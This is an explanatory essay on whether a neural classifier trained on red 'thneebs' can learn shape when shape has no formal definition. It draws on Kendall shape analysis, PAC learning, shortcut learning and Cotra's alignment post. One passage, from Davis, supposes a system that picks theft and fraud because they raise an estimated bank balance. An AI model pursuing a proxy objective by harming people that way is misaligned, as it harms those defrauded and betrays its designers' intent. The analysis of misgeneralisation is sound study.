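# Can a classifier learn a concept, such as shape, that nobody can formally define?

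## The problem: a classifier trained on red objects of one shape

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are large formulas full of adjustable numbers. Programmers set those numbers by training the network on labelled pictures, because nobody has been able to write a rule that decides, for every possible picture, whether it shows a cat or an object of a certain shape. Without such a rule, it is unclear what it means to say that a trained network has learned the category or failed to learn it.

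In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra shows readers several "thneebs", all red and all the same shape. She then shows two new objects, one with the thneeb shape in another colour and one that is red but has another shape, and asks which is the thneeb. Cotra expects people to choose by shape, but expects a neural network trained on red thneebs to choose the red object. A network that has learned to recognise red already classifies every training picture correctly, so further training does little to make it use shape instead.

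Cotra grants that programmers who wanted a shape-recogniser may call this a failure, but says there would be "no logically-deducible error or failure going on". The training set-up merely had different starting assumptions from people's, and "We can't prove that the human assumptions are correct." Both points seem right, but explaining how they fit together takes some care.

### Training on labelled pictures

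A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford course lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a colour picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high. It has three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, 1.44 million in all, and they all change when the camera moves. Programmers can write out a procedure for sorting a list of numbers but not for recognising a cat, so they collect examples instead.

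The method is supervised learning, which starts from a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), each a picture and its label, and a function f(x, W) that gives any picture x a score for every label. W is the set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The simplest such function in the lecture multiplies the picture by a table of weights and adds a constant for each label. With pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and ten labels, it has 30,730 parameters. A neural network stacks many such steps, with a simple operation between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

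A loss measures how badly the function does on the training set. One common choice turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A network that puts probability 0.5 on the correct label has a loss of 0.69 for that picture, and one that puts 0.99 on it has a loss of 0.01. The total is the average:

L(W) = (1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ, W), yᵢ)

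Gradient descent reduces the loss. The weights start at random values. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In a supplement to the thneeb post, Cotra describes this process as searching over programs, whereas ordinary programming means writing one.

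Only training pictures enter into L, but f(x, W) returns an answer for every possible grid of numbers. There are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of pictures that size, has 50,000 for training. Training never compares the network's answers for the other pictures with a label. Most of those pictures are meaningless static. All of them are technically images, as *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on specifying vision systems, points out, and nobody can describe which ones make sense. The mapping from pictures to labels that the trained network computes is called the learned function, and its behaviour outside the training set is called its generalisation.

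### Concepts with and without a formal specification

A formal specification is an explicit rule or program that gives the correct answer for every possible input. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines it as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do".

The concept "has an even number of dark pixels" has a formal definition: a pixel is dark if its three numbers average less than 128, and the answer is yes if the number of dark pixels is even. A few lines of code can apply this definition to any grid, including static. If a network trained on this concept answers yes to a picture with 301 dark pixels, anyone can prove it wrong by counting them.

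"Has this shape" seems to have no such rule. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They suggest specifying what the whole car must do instead, such as keep a minimum distance from any object. That works for a car, but it doesn't help with a classifier whose only job is to recognize the category. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, from 2018, tries defining "pedestrian" by legs, arms, torso and head, and observes that each of these is as hard to specify as "pedestrian" itself. *CAMUS* points out that the difficulty is also circular, because anyone with a faultless method for finding the pedestrians in a picture would already have solved the problem that the specification was for.

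A concept can have an exact definition and still be hard to learn. If each pixel is reduced to dark or light, the even-number rule becomes what learning theorists call parity. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent with a little noise, on a network with one hidden layer, fails to produce anything meaningful for any fixed parity above some minimal size. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that the starting weights matter. For parity over all the inputs, starting weights drawn at random from two opposite values allow efficient learning, but adding enough random noise to those weights prevents it. Before we can say whether a classifier can learn a concept that has no definition, we have to decide what would count as learning it.

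### What the training data leave open

Suppose the designers of a warehouse system want it to find thneebs automatically. The intended concept is the category they have in mind, objects of the thneeb shape. They photograph what is on the shelves, where every thneeb happens to be red, and a worker labels the photographs. The data-generation process is everything that produced these examples, including both the choice of pictures and the labelling. Training then produces a network that classifies red things as thneebs, which is the learned function. People casually call all three "thneeb".

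The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a learning task in two ways and treats them as nearly the same. The first definition is the true probability of each label given each picture. The second is the cue that matters to the people who will use the system, where a cue is a property of a picture that can serve to classify it, such as colour or outline. The textbook adds that tasks are not inherent to the data and are "always defined by humans". In the warehouse the two definitions differ. If the true probabilities are those of the data-generation process, a blue thneeb has no true label probabilities, because the training distribution (the probabilities with which the process yields each kind of picture and label) gives it probability zero. The labels also don't show which cue the worker used. A worker who judges by shape and another who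 judges by colour would type identical labels, because they would disagree only over objects that never arrive.

Cotra's example includes only positive cases. A classifier needs at least two labels, so suppose everything else in the warehouse is blue and has a different shape.

| | Thneeb shape | Another shape |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Filled: label "thneeb" | Empty |
| **Blue** | Empty | Filled: label "not a thneeb" |

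Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call such a training set diagonal because it fills only the diagonal cells of the colour-shape grid. They built several to find out which cue networks use. On simple drawn figures, the networks overwhelmingly used colour. If a function assigns one label to each cell, sixteen functions are possible, and four of them fit the training data perfectly: they accept anything red, anything thneeb-shaped, anything that is either, or only what is both. Cotra's choice between a red recogniser and a shape recogniser therefore leaves out two of the four, and a real network has even more options because its output can vary within a cell.

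This is an example of underdetermination, in which many functions agree on all the training examples and differ elsewhere. More data of the same kind would not fix it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general case, in which a training procedure could return many predictors that do about equally well on the training distribution and generalise differently beyond it. The usual test, on pictures held back from training, does not detect the problem because those pictures come from the same two filled cells. The red-recogniser and the shape-recogniser both score 100 per cent on them, but the red-recogniser scores 50 per cent when it is judged by shape on all four cells, with the four cells weighted equally.

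In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) tested a small version of this problem, with position in place of colour. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the objects changed places it did no better than random guessing, so it had been relying on position. Position was a proxy, a cue that matches the intended concept in the training data but can fail to match it elsewhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule is the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people usually sort such pictures by shape.

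What exposes a proxy is a picture from an empty cell, where two cues point to different labels. Researchers call this a cue conflict.

### Four questions in one

Arguments about cases like the thneebs tend to mix several questions. The easiest to answer is how the model will behave on new pictures. We can test this by showing it a blue thneeb and a red object of another shape and recording how it classifies each. Cotra expects a network to classify by color, but this prediction could turn out false for a particular network. Anyone who plans to use the classifier needs to know how it will behave, whatever they think about concepts.

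It is harder to say whether any fact makes the learned function a function for *shape*. The case in the table seems clear, because a network that accepts red things and rejects blue thneebs does not recognise the shape. A network that accepts thneebs in blue, green and stripes is less clear, because its answers so far also fit "has that number of corners", "has that shape and is lit from above", and any number of odder categories. Further tests will rule out some of these and leave others. Whether anything else about the network or its surroundings singles out one category is an open question.

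Something counts as an error only by some standard, and the loss cannot be that standard here, because all four functions can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Cotra's remark means only that no error follows by logic from the training data. There may still be an error by a standard outside the data, such as what the designers wanted. Mucsányi and colleagues use such a standard. They speak of misspecification when a model ends up with the incorrect cue, and which cue is correct depends on the task that somebody chooses for the model in deployment. Cotra's remark is not about what the network learned, and Cotra is quite definite that it recognises red.

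Finally, the dispute might be only about words. Two engineers might agree on the network's weights, on all its outputs so far, and on what the designers wanted, yet one says it failed to learn shape and the other says it learned red and nothing failed. If they also expect the same future outputs and would make the same repairs, they seem to disagree only about the word "failed". But if one thinks a network that has learned shape will handle silhouettes, and the other expects nothing in particular, then "learned shape" implies a prediction they can test.

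On the data-fitting view, a trained network is a curve fitted to examples, and it is loose talk to say that it learned or missed a concept. Zack M. Davis's slogan for this, in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024), is "the model is the dataset". Sceptics who follow the philosopher Saul Kripke deny that any fact settles which concept was learned, since a finite record fits endlessly many rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies his argument to trained models. Others answer that people have the concept of shape without being able to define it, and that a network which sorts by shape as competently as people do has it in the same sense. Another reply is that what counts as an error is set outside the network, by the designers' intentions, by the way a community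 uses and corrects the word, or by the history that gave the network its job. And some hold that simplicity and the structure of the world favour certain concepts, so the examples can single one out, although in the warehouse that concept may well be red rather than a shape.

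## Can shape be defined formally?

Mathematicians and vision scientists have written down many rules for shape, some simple enough to apply with a pocket calculator, although all of these views assume that nobody can write one. It is less clear whether any of the rules matches what people use to pick out a thneeb.

### Kendall's definition

*The many facets of shape* (Todd and Petrov, 2022) gives a widely used definition, under which two figures have the same shape if some combination of moving, turning, reflecting and uniformly resizing makes one coincide with the other. A triangle photocopied at twice the size, for example, keeps its shape. Kendall's *A Survey of the Statistical Theory of Shape* (1989) reviews a theory he introduced in 1977, which defines shape for any set of k points.

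To apply it, someone marks the same k points, or landmarks, in the same order on each figure. The corners of a polygon would do. Centring removes position: each landmark xᵢ becomes xᵢ − x̄, where x̄ is the average of all the landmarks. Scaling removes size, by dividing the centred coordinates by the centroid size:

S = √(Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

Here ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ is the distance from landmark xᵢ to the average, x̄. Kendall called the result, Z, the pre-shape because it still contains the figure's orientation. The last step groups Z with all its rotated copies, and that group is the shape. Describing a triangle in the plane takes six numbers: two for position, one for size, one for rotation and two for shape.

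To compare two figures, we turn one pre-shape until its landmarks lie as close as possible to those of the other. *Shape Space and Distances*, a course chapter on statistical shape analysis, defines several such measures, known as Procrustes distances. One of them is:

d = minimum over all rotations Γ of ‖Z₂ − Z₁Γ‖

The distance runs from 0, for identical shapes, to √2, about 1.41. Suppose a square has corners at (±1, ±1) and a rectangle has corners at (±2, ±1), so both are already centred. Their centroid sizes are √8 and √20. After scaling, the square's top right corner is at (0.35, 0.35) and the rectangle's is at (0.45, 0.22). No rotation brings the four pairs of corners closer together, so the distance is 0.32. Any other square, whatever its size, position or angle, is at distance 0 from the first. "Lies within 0.05 of a square" is therefore a formal specification for sets of four landmarks,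 just as "has an even number of dark pixels" is one for pictures.

### Letters and cats

In a plain typeface, the letter "d" is a "p" rotated 180 degrees. We can place three landmarks on the "p", at the bare end of the stem (0, 0), the other end of the stem (0, 3), and the outermost point of the bowl (1, 2). The shape distance between these landmarks and the matching ones on the "d" is exactly 0, so the two letters have the same Kendall shape, even though readers treat them as different letters.

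The letter "q" is a mirror image of "p", and no rotation in the plane can flip a figure over, so the distance between them is 0.69 rather than 0. Under the definition that allows reflection, "p", "q", "b" and "d" all have the same shape. The distance also depends on how someone pairs the landmarks. For "p" and "d", it rises from 0 to 0.79 if someone pairs the lower ends of the stems instead of the bare ends. *The continuous Procrustes distance between two surfaces* (2011) describes it as a general weakness that a person has to choose the corresponding points and that the distance depends heavily on the choice.

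A defender of Kendall could say that "p" and "d" have the same shape, and that letters are categories of shape plus orientation. That seems fair, but a similar defense is harder to make for a cat. Suppose we mark a cat's nose, the middle of its back and the base of its tail, and these three landmarks are evenly spaced along a line when the cat stretches out and around a circle when it curls up. The distance between the two poses is 0.77, more than between "p" and "q". A stretched dog whose three landmarks are also evenly spaced along a line is at distance 0 from the stretched cat. Extra landmarks could separate the dog from the cat, but they would not give the cat's two poses the same shape.

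Todd and Petrov raise the same difficulty about heads, houses and airplanes. People recognise a head across ages, expressions and caricatures, and even in cubist paintings. If they do this by shape, as most researchers believe, then their notion of shape has to cover all that variation, and classical geometry can't supply such a notion. One could reply that "cat" names a kind of animal, not a shape. For thneebs, Kendall's definition might work well if they are rigid objects from a single mould, but it won't if they bend.

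The obvious fix is to allow more transformations. Todd and Petrov describe a hierarchy that goes back to the mathematician Felix Klein, in which each level allows more changes than the one below. If stretching and shearing don't count as changes of shape, every triangle has the same shape and a circle has the same shape as an ellipse. But these transformations keep straight lines straight, so they can't uncurl the cat's back. Topology allows any continuous bending, so the cat can uncurl, but the outlines of a head and a hand are then equivalent too.

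Different measures of shape change also disagree with each other. Todd and Petrov compare two ways of altering a square: moving one corner sideways, or moving one side so that the square becomes a rectangle. Moving the corner is the smaller change by Procrustes distance, but the larger one by a measure that compares only corner angles, because a rectangle has the same angles as a square. People notice the moved corner more easily, apparently because it stops two sides from being parallel. Todd and Petrov know of no objective measure that predicts people's overall pattern of sensitivity.

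### Skeletons

Another definition represents a figure by its internal structure. Harry Blum's medial axis is the set of centres of all the disks that fit inside a figure and touch its boundary in at least two places. Equivalently, if the figure were a field of dry grass and someone lit the whole edge at once, the axis would be where the fires met. For the 4-by-2 rectangle above, the axis is a line along the middle with a diagonal branch running into each corner.

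A skeleton like this suits animals because when a cat bends a leg, the branch for the leg bends too but stays attached in the same place. But this definition also has problems. A tiny bump on the outline can add a branch, so researchers have had to devise ways of pruning such branches. A gazelle and a giraffe have much the same branching pattern, so telling them apart requires comparing the lengths of the branches. And a cat that tucks in its legs has a nearly oval silhouette, whose skeleton has no branches for the legs.

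People probably use something like a skeleton when they compare objects, though clearly not only that. In *Skeletal descriptions of shape provide unique perceptual information for object recognition*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2019) built 150 three-dimensional objects from 30 skeletons, each with five different surface forms, and asked 42 people whether pairs of objects were the same or different. Similarity of skeleton correlated with these judgements at 0.30, while noise in the data limited even a perfect model to about 0.50. Four rival models, two of them neural networks, did about as well individually. But a third of the variation that the five models explained together was explained only by the skeleton model, a larger unique share than any other model had.

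For simple geometric figures, a model that compares features such as right angles, parallel sides and equal lengths predicts how similar the figures look to people better than skeleton measures do. Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, had 330 people search for the odd one out among nine four-sided figures, and used their speed and accuracy to measure how similar the figures looked. The feature model carried 3.6 times the weight of a neural network in predicting the results, and two skeleton measures also did significantly worse than the feature model. Its advantage shrank but did not disappear when the researchers left out squares and other figures with familiar names.

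### Combining a hundred measures

If each measure captures part of what people see, it makes sense to combine them. Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity*, did this on a large scale with a model named ShapeComp. They collected 25,712 animal silhouettes and computed 109 descriptors for each, from simple ones such as area and perimeter to summaries of the skeleton. For each descriptor they divided the difference between two silhouettes by the largest difference in the collection, which put all 109 on a common scale. The overall distance is then:

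D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₀₉²)

Many descriptors overlap, and 22 combined dimensions account for over 95 per cent of the variation among the animals. Those 22 dimensions are ShapeComp.

The team then tested ShapeComp on unfamiliar shapes generated by a neural network trained on the silhouettes. Fourteen people rated the similarity of 250 pairs, and ShapeComp distance correlated with their average ratings at 0.91, even though the researchers had not fitted the model to any human judgements. Several standard object-recognition networks predicted the ratings much less well.

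On real animals, the distance built from all 109 descriptors reached only 0.63. Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that people were partly judging by what the animals were, so two rabbits seemed alike because both were rabbits. If so, everyday judgements of shape are not purely geometric, even when someone asks for a geometric judgement. The researchers also list limits of the model, including that it works on flat silhouettes and can't handle objects partly hidden behind others. They think that no single descriptor captures all of human shape similarity, and that people may weight the descriptors differently from task to task.

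Later work supports the idea of several dimensions, but not always the same ones. Dehn, Maiello and colleagues (2025), in *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin of novel, but natural, stimuli*, 3D-printed enlarged models of tadpole cells and asked people to arrange them by similarity of shape. A weighted sum of people's ratings on eight features predicted the arrangements about as well as one person's arrangement predicted another's. The two most useful features were spikiness and size, although Kendall's definition of shape excludes size.

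ShapeComp measures similarity, but it is easy to turn into a rule for a category. People rated shapes within about 0.5 units of each other as highly similar, so the warehouse designers could define a thneeb as anything whose silhouette lies within 0.5 units of a chosen one. This rule would classify every silhouette, but the cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and the rule might reject a thneeb seen from an odd angle.

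A formal definition of shape also doesn't formally define when a picture shows an object of that shape. Every definition so far applies to landmarks, outlines or solid models, whereas a classifier receives a grid of pixel values. *Learning the Geometry of Data* (Choi, Dao Duc and colleagues, 2026), a review of shape analysis, notes that scanners and cameras generally don't deliver shapes as raw data, so software has to extract them. This is easy for a dark object on a white shelf, but tracing a pedestrian's outline in a street photograph requires finding the pedestrian, which is the circularity that *CAMUS* pointed out.

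### Why everyday concepts resist definition

Many other concepts are also hard to define formally. In the classical theory of concepts, a concept is a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, as when a bachelor is defined as an unmarried man. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued against this theory in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using the example of games. Board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common. Many have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose. Games have overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and gait among relatives, which Wittgenstein called family resemblances.

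According to Rule and Piantadosi (2025) in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar verdict after examining attempts in linguistics, philosophy and psychology to define ordinary concepts in terms of simpler ones. He judged that all the attempts had failed, except those for concepts that people had designed to have definitions, such as "prime number". Rule and Piantadosi reject much of what Fodor concluded from this, but they agree that the search for definitions has had little success.

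Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, contrasts defining a concept by giving conditions with defining it by listing everything it applies to, as one might define "metro" by pointing to every metro system on earth. A labelled training set is a small part of such a list. For shapes, the full list would never end, so someone or something has to extend the partial one.

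### What "shape can't be defined" might mean

Kendall formally defined at least one notion of shape, so the claim that shape can't be defined is false if it means that no notion of shape has a formal definition.

The claim that nobody can formally define shape is much more plausible if it means that no existing definition matches the everyday notion. Todd and Petrov conclude that shape is a collection of attributes whose importance varies with context, so no single definition suits every situation. For example, a toolmaker needs exact lengths and angles, but a biologist sorting species may not. The examples of the letters, the cats and the tadpole cells support the same conclusion.

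The claim that no definition *could* match the everyday concept is stronger. Repeated failure is some evidence for it, but family resemblance doesn't prove it. For example, a formal rule could define a category as everything with at least two of the features A, B and C. Its members need not share any one feature, since one may have A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. Wittgenstein's example therefore counts against short definitions that name a common feature, but not against long, messy rules. A more serious obstacle is that a formal specification must give one verdict on every input, while people hesitate over some objects and change their judgments depending on their purpose. Any exact rule would have to settle cases that the everyday concept leaves open.

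A trained network is itself a rule, which directly answers the claim that no rule could exist. A patient person could apply the previous section's linear classifier by hand to any picture of the right size. Bigger networks are unreadable, but they are also complete rules. Rule and Piantadosi argue similarly that if the mind is a computation, every concept in it can be described in terms of simpler computations, even if it cannot be described in terms of simpler concepts. They compare this to a text file, which is made of bits rather than smaller text files.

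This reply works against anyone who thinks that no rule can sort by shape. But it doesn't give the designers the specification they lacked, which has to be correct as well as complete. The network that accepts everything red is also a complete rule, but the wrong one. Todd and Petrov describe a network that labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after someone adds faint noise to the picture. If the network's rule were the definition of "gibbon", the picture would show a gibbon, so we need a standard other than the network to say that it made a mistake.

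Finally, someone might accept that shape has no adequate definition but deny that learning needs one. This is right about training, because gradient descent never uses a definition. Having one wouldn't guarantee success either, as the parity results showed. Freiesleben cites a theorem that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but stresses that training may not find the right one. The missing definition does make the result harder to check. Thneebs have nothing like dark pixels to count, so the designers have to rely on people's judgement, or on a partial definition such as a distance between silhouettes, and then defend that choice.

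## The view that a model only fits the process that produced its data

On the data-fitting view, the pictures, labels and loss used in gradient descent are enough to describe the trained classifier. The classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given picture, under whatever process produced the examples. In the warehouse example, a network that accepts everything red has estimated those probabilities correctly. Saying that it "missed the shape" means, on this view, only that the designers had hoped for something else.

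### The best possible classifier

Let X be a picture and Y its label, and suppose the data-generation process yields each pair with some probability. A classifier h gives one label, h(x), to each picture x. For a single picture, h is wrong whenever the process attaches a different label, which happens with probability 1 − P(Y = h(x) | X = x). The overall error rate averages this over all pictures, weighted by how often the process yields each one:

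error(h) = Σₓ P(X = x) · [1 − P(Y = h(x) | X = x)]

We can pick the label for each picture independently of the others, so the sum is smallest when each term is as small as possible. That gives the rule:

h*(x) = the label y with the highest P(Y = y | X = x)

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each picture the label that the process is most likely to give it. If the process labels a certain picture of a dented object "thneeb" 75 per cent of the time, the best answer is "thneeb". That answer is wrong 25 per cent of the time, and no classifier can do better on that picture.

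Networks usually train on the logarithmic loss rather than the error rate, but the conclusion is similar. If the true probability of "thneeb" is p and the network's output is q, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is zero when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. For the dented object, the expected loss is 0.56 at q = 0.75, 0.65 at q = 0.9 and 0.69 at q = 0.5. Reducing this loss therefore pushes the network's outputs towards the label probabilities.

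Neither shape nor colour appears in this derivation, and the formulas would be the same if the workers had sorted the objects by smell. People do have to choose the loss, and Freiesleben points out that this requires judging, for example, whether calling a leopard an elephant should count as a worse error than calling it a cheetah. But that judgement is about how serious different errors are, not about what makes something a leopard.

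Freiesleben distinguishes the conditional probabilities that networks do learn from the human concepts they might learn. The standard theorems don't prove that networks learn these probabilities, because they require a family of functions with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way), and Freiesleben gives the VC dimension of neural networks as infinite. Freiesleben instead infers from networks' practical success that they approximate the optimal predictor well in many settings. Freiesleben also thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, so the data-fitting view goes further than Freiesleben does.

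### What learning theory calls a concept

Computer scientists have had a theory of concept learning since the 1980s, and it includes only a minimal account of what a concept is. Valiant (1984) began *A Theory of the Learnable* with the fact that people recognise tables but find it difficult to say how they do it. He counted a concept as learned once a machine has a program for recognising it that nobody supplied.

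In this theory a concept is a set of inputs. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, a survey by Kearns, Li, Valiant and colleagues, describes each object by n yes-or-no attributes. With ten attributes there are 1,024 possible objects, and every subset of them is a concept. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts, a number with 309 digits, so hardly any of them have names.

Learning a concept F means finding a rule g that rarely disagrees with it. Examples come from two fixed but unknown distributions, D⁺ over the members of F and D⁻ over everything else. Someone sets an error limit ε and a failure limit δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a rule g for which:

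D⁺(members that g rejects) < ε  and  D⁻(non-members that g accepts) < ε

The learning algorithm must do this for every concept in a chosen class, for every D⁺ and D⁻, and for all ε and δ above zero. Its running time must be polynomial in the number of attributes, the length of the rule, 1/ε and 1/δ. The definition allows an error rate of up to ε because unusual cases may be too rare to appear in training, and a failure probability of up to δ because a sample may be very unrepresentative.

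Kearns and colleagues illustrate this with lions. Suppose that lions are exactly the large mammals with claws and four legs. The algorithm starts with a rule that requires every attribute and its opposite, then removes the requirements that each new lion doesn't meet. For example, it removes "has a mane" when it sees the first lion without one. With n attributes, a sample of (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln 1/δ) lions is enough. For ten attributes, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 3,040 lions.

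If all the examples came from a circus, "has claws" might be enough to tell the lions from the other animals, and that rule would count as a success under the theory. Kearns and colleagues write that their formulae are "not intended as Platonic descriptions of categories". They also consider a sample that happens to include no midget lions, so the learned rule wrongly requires lions to be large. They say this error is not serious because such lions are rare in D⁺, the distribution of positive examples.

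The warehouse example works like the circus example. Let F be the set of thneeb-shaped objects. D⁺ yields only red thneebs, and D⁻ yields only blue objects of other shapes. The rule "accept anything red" has zero error under both distributions, so it meets the definition's conditions for having learned *thneeb shape*, however small ε is. It also meets the conditions for having learned *red* and *red or thneeb-shaped*. Anyone who says that this network failed to learn the shape must mean something else by "learn", and someone who holds the data-fitting view can fairly ask them what they mean.

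These guarantees cover only new examples from the same source. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) lists as an essential assumption that training examples and new ones come independently from a single unknown distribution. Valiant illustrates this with an urn of marbles of at most S types. After 200(S + ln 100) draws, one can be 99 per cent confident of having seen the types that make up 99 per cent of the urn. For ten types, that is about 2,920 draws. The result holds whatever the proportions of the types, but it does not apply to a different urn.

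### "The model is the dataset"

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis makes the case in engineering terms, using the long phrase in the title instead of "neural network" throughout to avoid suggesting that engineers are training an animal. Davis compares training a network to fitting a line through points. Squared error measures how far a line is from some data, so it has no implications until someone supplies the data. Davis asks, "Mean squared error of what?" Likewise, no loss is by itself a loss for shape or for colour. One commenter called this a difference in terminology, because people who talk about a network's loss usually mean the loss on its training data. That seems right, but it doesn't affect Davis's main point that the examples determine what the loss rewards.

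Davis also quotes a saying among engineers that if a network surprises you, you haven't looked at your training data closely enough. Suppose a system estimates how much each action will add to a bank account and then searches for the one that adds the most. It would tend to choose theft and fraud if those raise the balance. Davis says this would happen because the designers approximated "the wrong function", even if the network generalised exactly as they expected.

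The thneeb example fits this account well. A designer who looks through the warehouse photographs can see that colour predicts the label perfectly, expect the network to learn to recognise red, and add photographs of blue thneebs. The designer needs the concept of the shape to know which blue objects to photograph, but neither the expectation nor the fix depends on whether the network has any concepts.

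### The empty cells

The conditional probability of a label is the probability of the picture and label together, divided by the probability of the picture. Suppose 30 per cent of the warehouse photographs show red thneebs, the other 70 per cent show blue objects of another shape, and the worker makes no mistakes. Treating each cell of the colour-shape grid as one kind of picture gives:

| Kind of picture | Share of all photographs | Share of all photographs that are of this kind and labelled "thneeb" | Probability of "thneeb" given this kind |
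|---|---|---|---|
| Red, thneeb shape | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 |
| Blue, another shape | 0.7 | 0 | 0 / 0.7 = 0 |
| Blue, thneeb shape | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0, undefined |
| Red, another shape | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0, undefined |

A few labelling mistakes would change the 1 and the 0 slightly, but they would not give 0/0 a value. In the formula for the error rate, a blue thneeb has P(X = x) = 0, so its term is zero whichever label h gives it. All four functions that fit the training data are therefore Bayes-optimal. Freiesleben notes in a footnote that, in general, the optimal predictor has fixed values only for inputs with probability above zero.

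This is a serious problem for the data-fitting view, because Cotra's question was about a blue thneeb. The network will return some answer for it, but saying that the network fits the data-generation process doesn't explain that answer, since the process defines no label probability for blue thneebs. Saying that the network learned shape doesn't explain the answer either, but it at least predicts what the answer will be.

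No method can solve this problem with the same data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers two candidate processes that agree on everything in the observed range. In the warehouse, these could be a worker who judges by shape and a worker who judges by colour. Because their labels are identical, any method for identifying the worker must return "shape" with the same probability, q, in both cases. Its error rate is 1 − q for the shape worker and q for the colour worker, which averages to one half, the same as tossing a coin.

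The paper distinguishes its argument from the better-known "no free lunch" theorem, which assumes that all labellings of the unseen inputs are equally likely and shows that every algorithm then does equally well on them. A critic can reject that assumption by arguing that the world is not so random. The argument about the two workers does not need that assumption, only two processes that someone considers plausible.

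*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) goes further, claiming that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data", meaning the region where the data have positive probability. Its reason is that the theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function holds only on a bounded region. This argument is weaker for pictures because pixel values run from 0 to 255. The set of all possible pictures is therefore bounded, and the theorem covers blue thneebs as well as red ones.

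### What the process would have done

A defender can reply that the process also covers objects that never reached the shelves. If a blue thneeb had arrived, the worker would have labelled it, and P(Y|X) should mean the probability of that label. This reply is sensible, and researchers can state it formally. *SEDGE* (2026), a paper on generating data with new combinations of features, separates the whole population from the part that ends up in the training set. A combination can have probability zero in the training set and still exist in the population, as blue thneebs might in another warehouse.

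Filling in the missing combination then requires assumptions. *SEDGE* requires that each feature has appeared in training in some combination, as both the thneeb shape and the colour blue have in the warehouse, but that isn't enough to determine how they combine. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) considers training data in which only one factor at a time is nonzero, and test data in which several are. The formulas a + b and a + b + 5ab agree whenever a or b is zero, but at a = b = 1 they give 2 and 7. The paper therefore assumes a particular form for how the factors combine, and works out what the data can identify given that form.

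The warehouse has an even worse problem, because colour and shape always change together. Suppose an object's score for "thneeb" is a simple sum, with r points for being red and s points for having the shape, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The red thneebs require r + s = 1. Blue objects of another shape score 0, as they should. A blue thneeb scores s, which could still be anything. If red objects of another shape had also arrived, labelled "not a thneeb", then r would be 0 and s would be 1, and the sum would classify the blue thneeb by its shape. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) says that flexible models such as neural networks extrapolate badly because they assume almost nothing about the process that generated the data.

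In practice, people naturally assume that the worker judges by shape and would have accepted a blue thneeb. The labels can't show this, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the worker's instructions or a conversation with the worker. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) describe a similar case, in which an annotator labels photographs "kitchen" that would also fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". They locate the concept of a kitchen in the annotator's brain, and say that the dataset alone cannot extend it to unseen kitchens unless the photographs vary in every respect that doesn't matter, such as lighting, materials and viewpoint.

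Either meaning of "the process" creates a difficulty for the data-fitting view. If it means only the training distribution, the red-recogniser fits it perfectly and hasn't failed, but the process doesn't determine how blue thneebs should be labelled. If it includes what the worker would have said, it does determine those labels. But if the worker judges by shape, the red-recogniser no longer fits the process, and "it failed to learn the shape" describes its failure fairly accurately. A defender could reasonably accept this and treat "the shape" as shorthand for the worker's likely answers, but would then have to give up the claim that talk of failure is loose.

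### Can theory predict the answers?

The defender could also leave the worker out and say that the data and the training method together determine the network's answers to new pictures. One of Davis's commenters objected that existing theory can't show this. An arbitrary function's output on one input doesn't constrain its output on another, so a theory of generalisation needs some notion of which functions are simple. According to the commenter, nobody has found a notion that matches what gradient descent produces.

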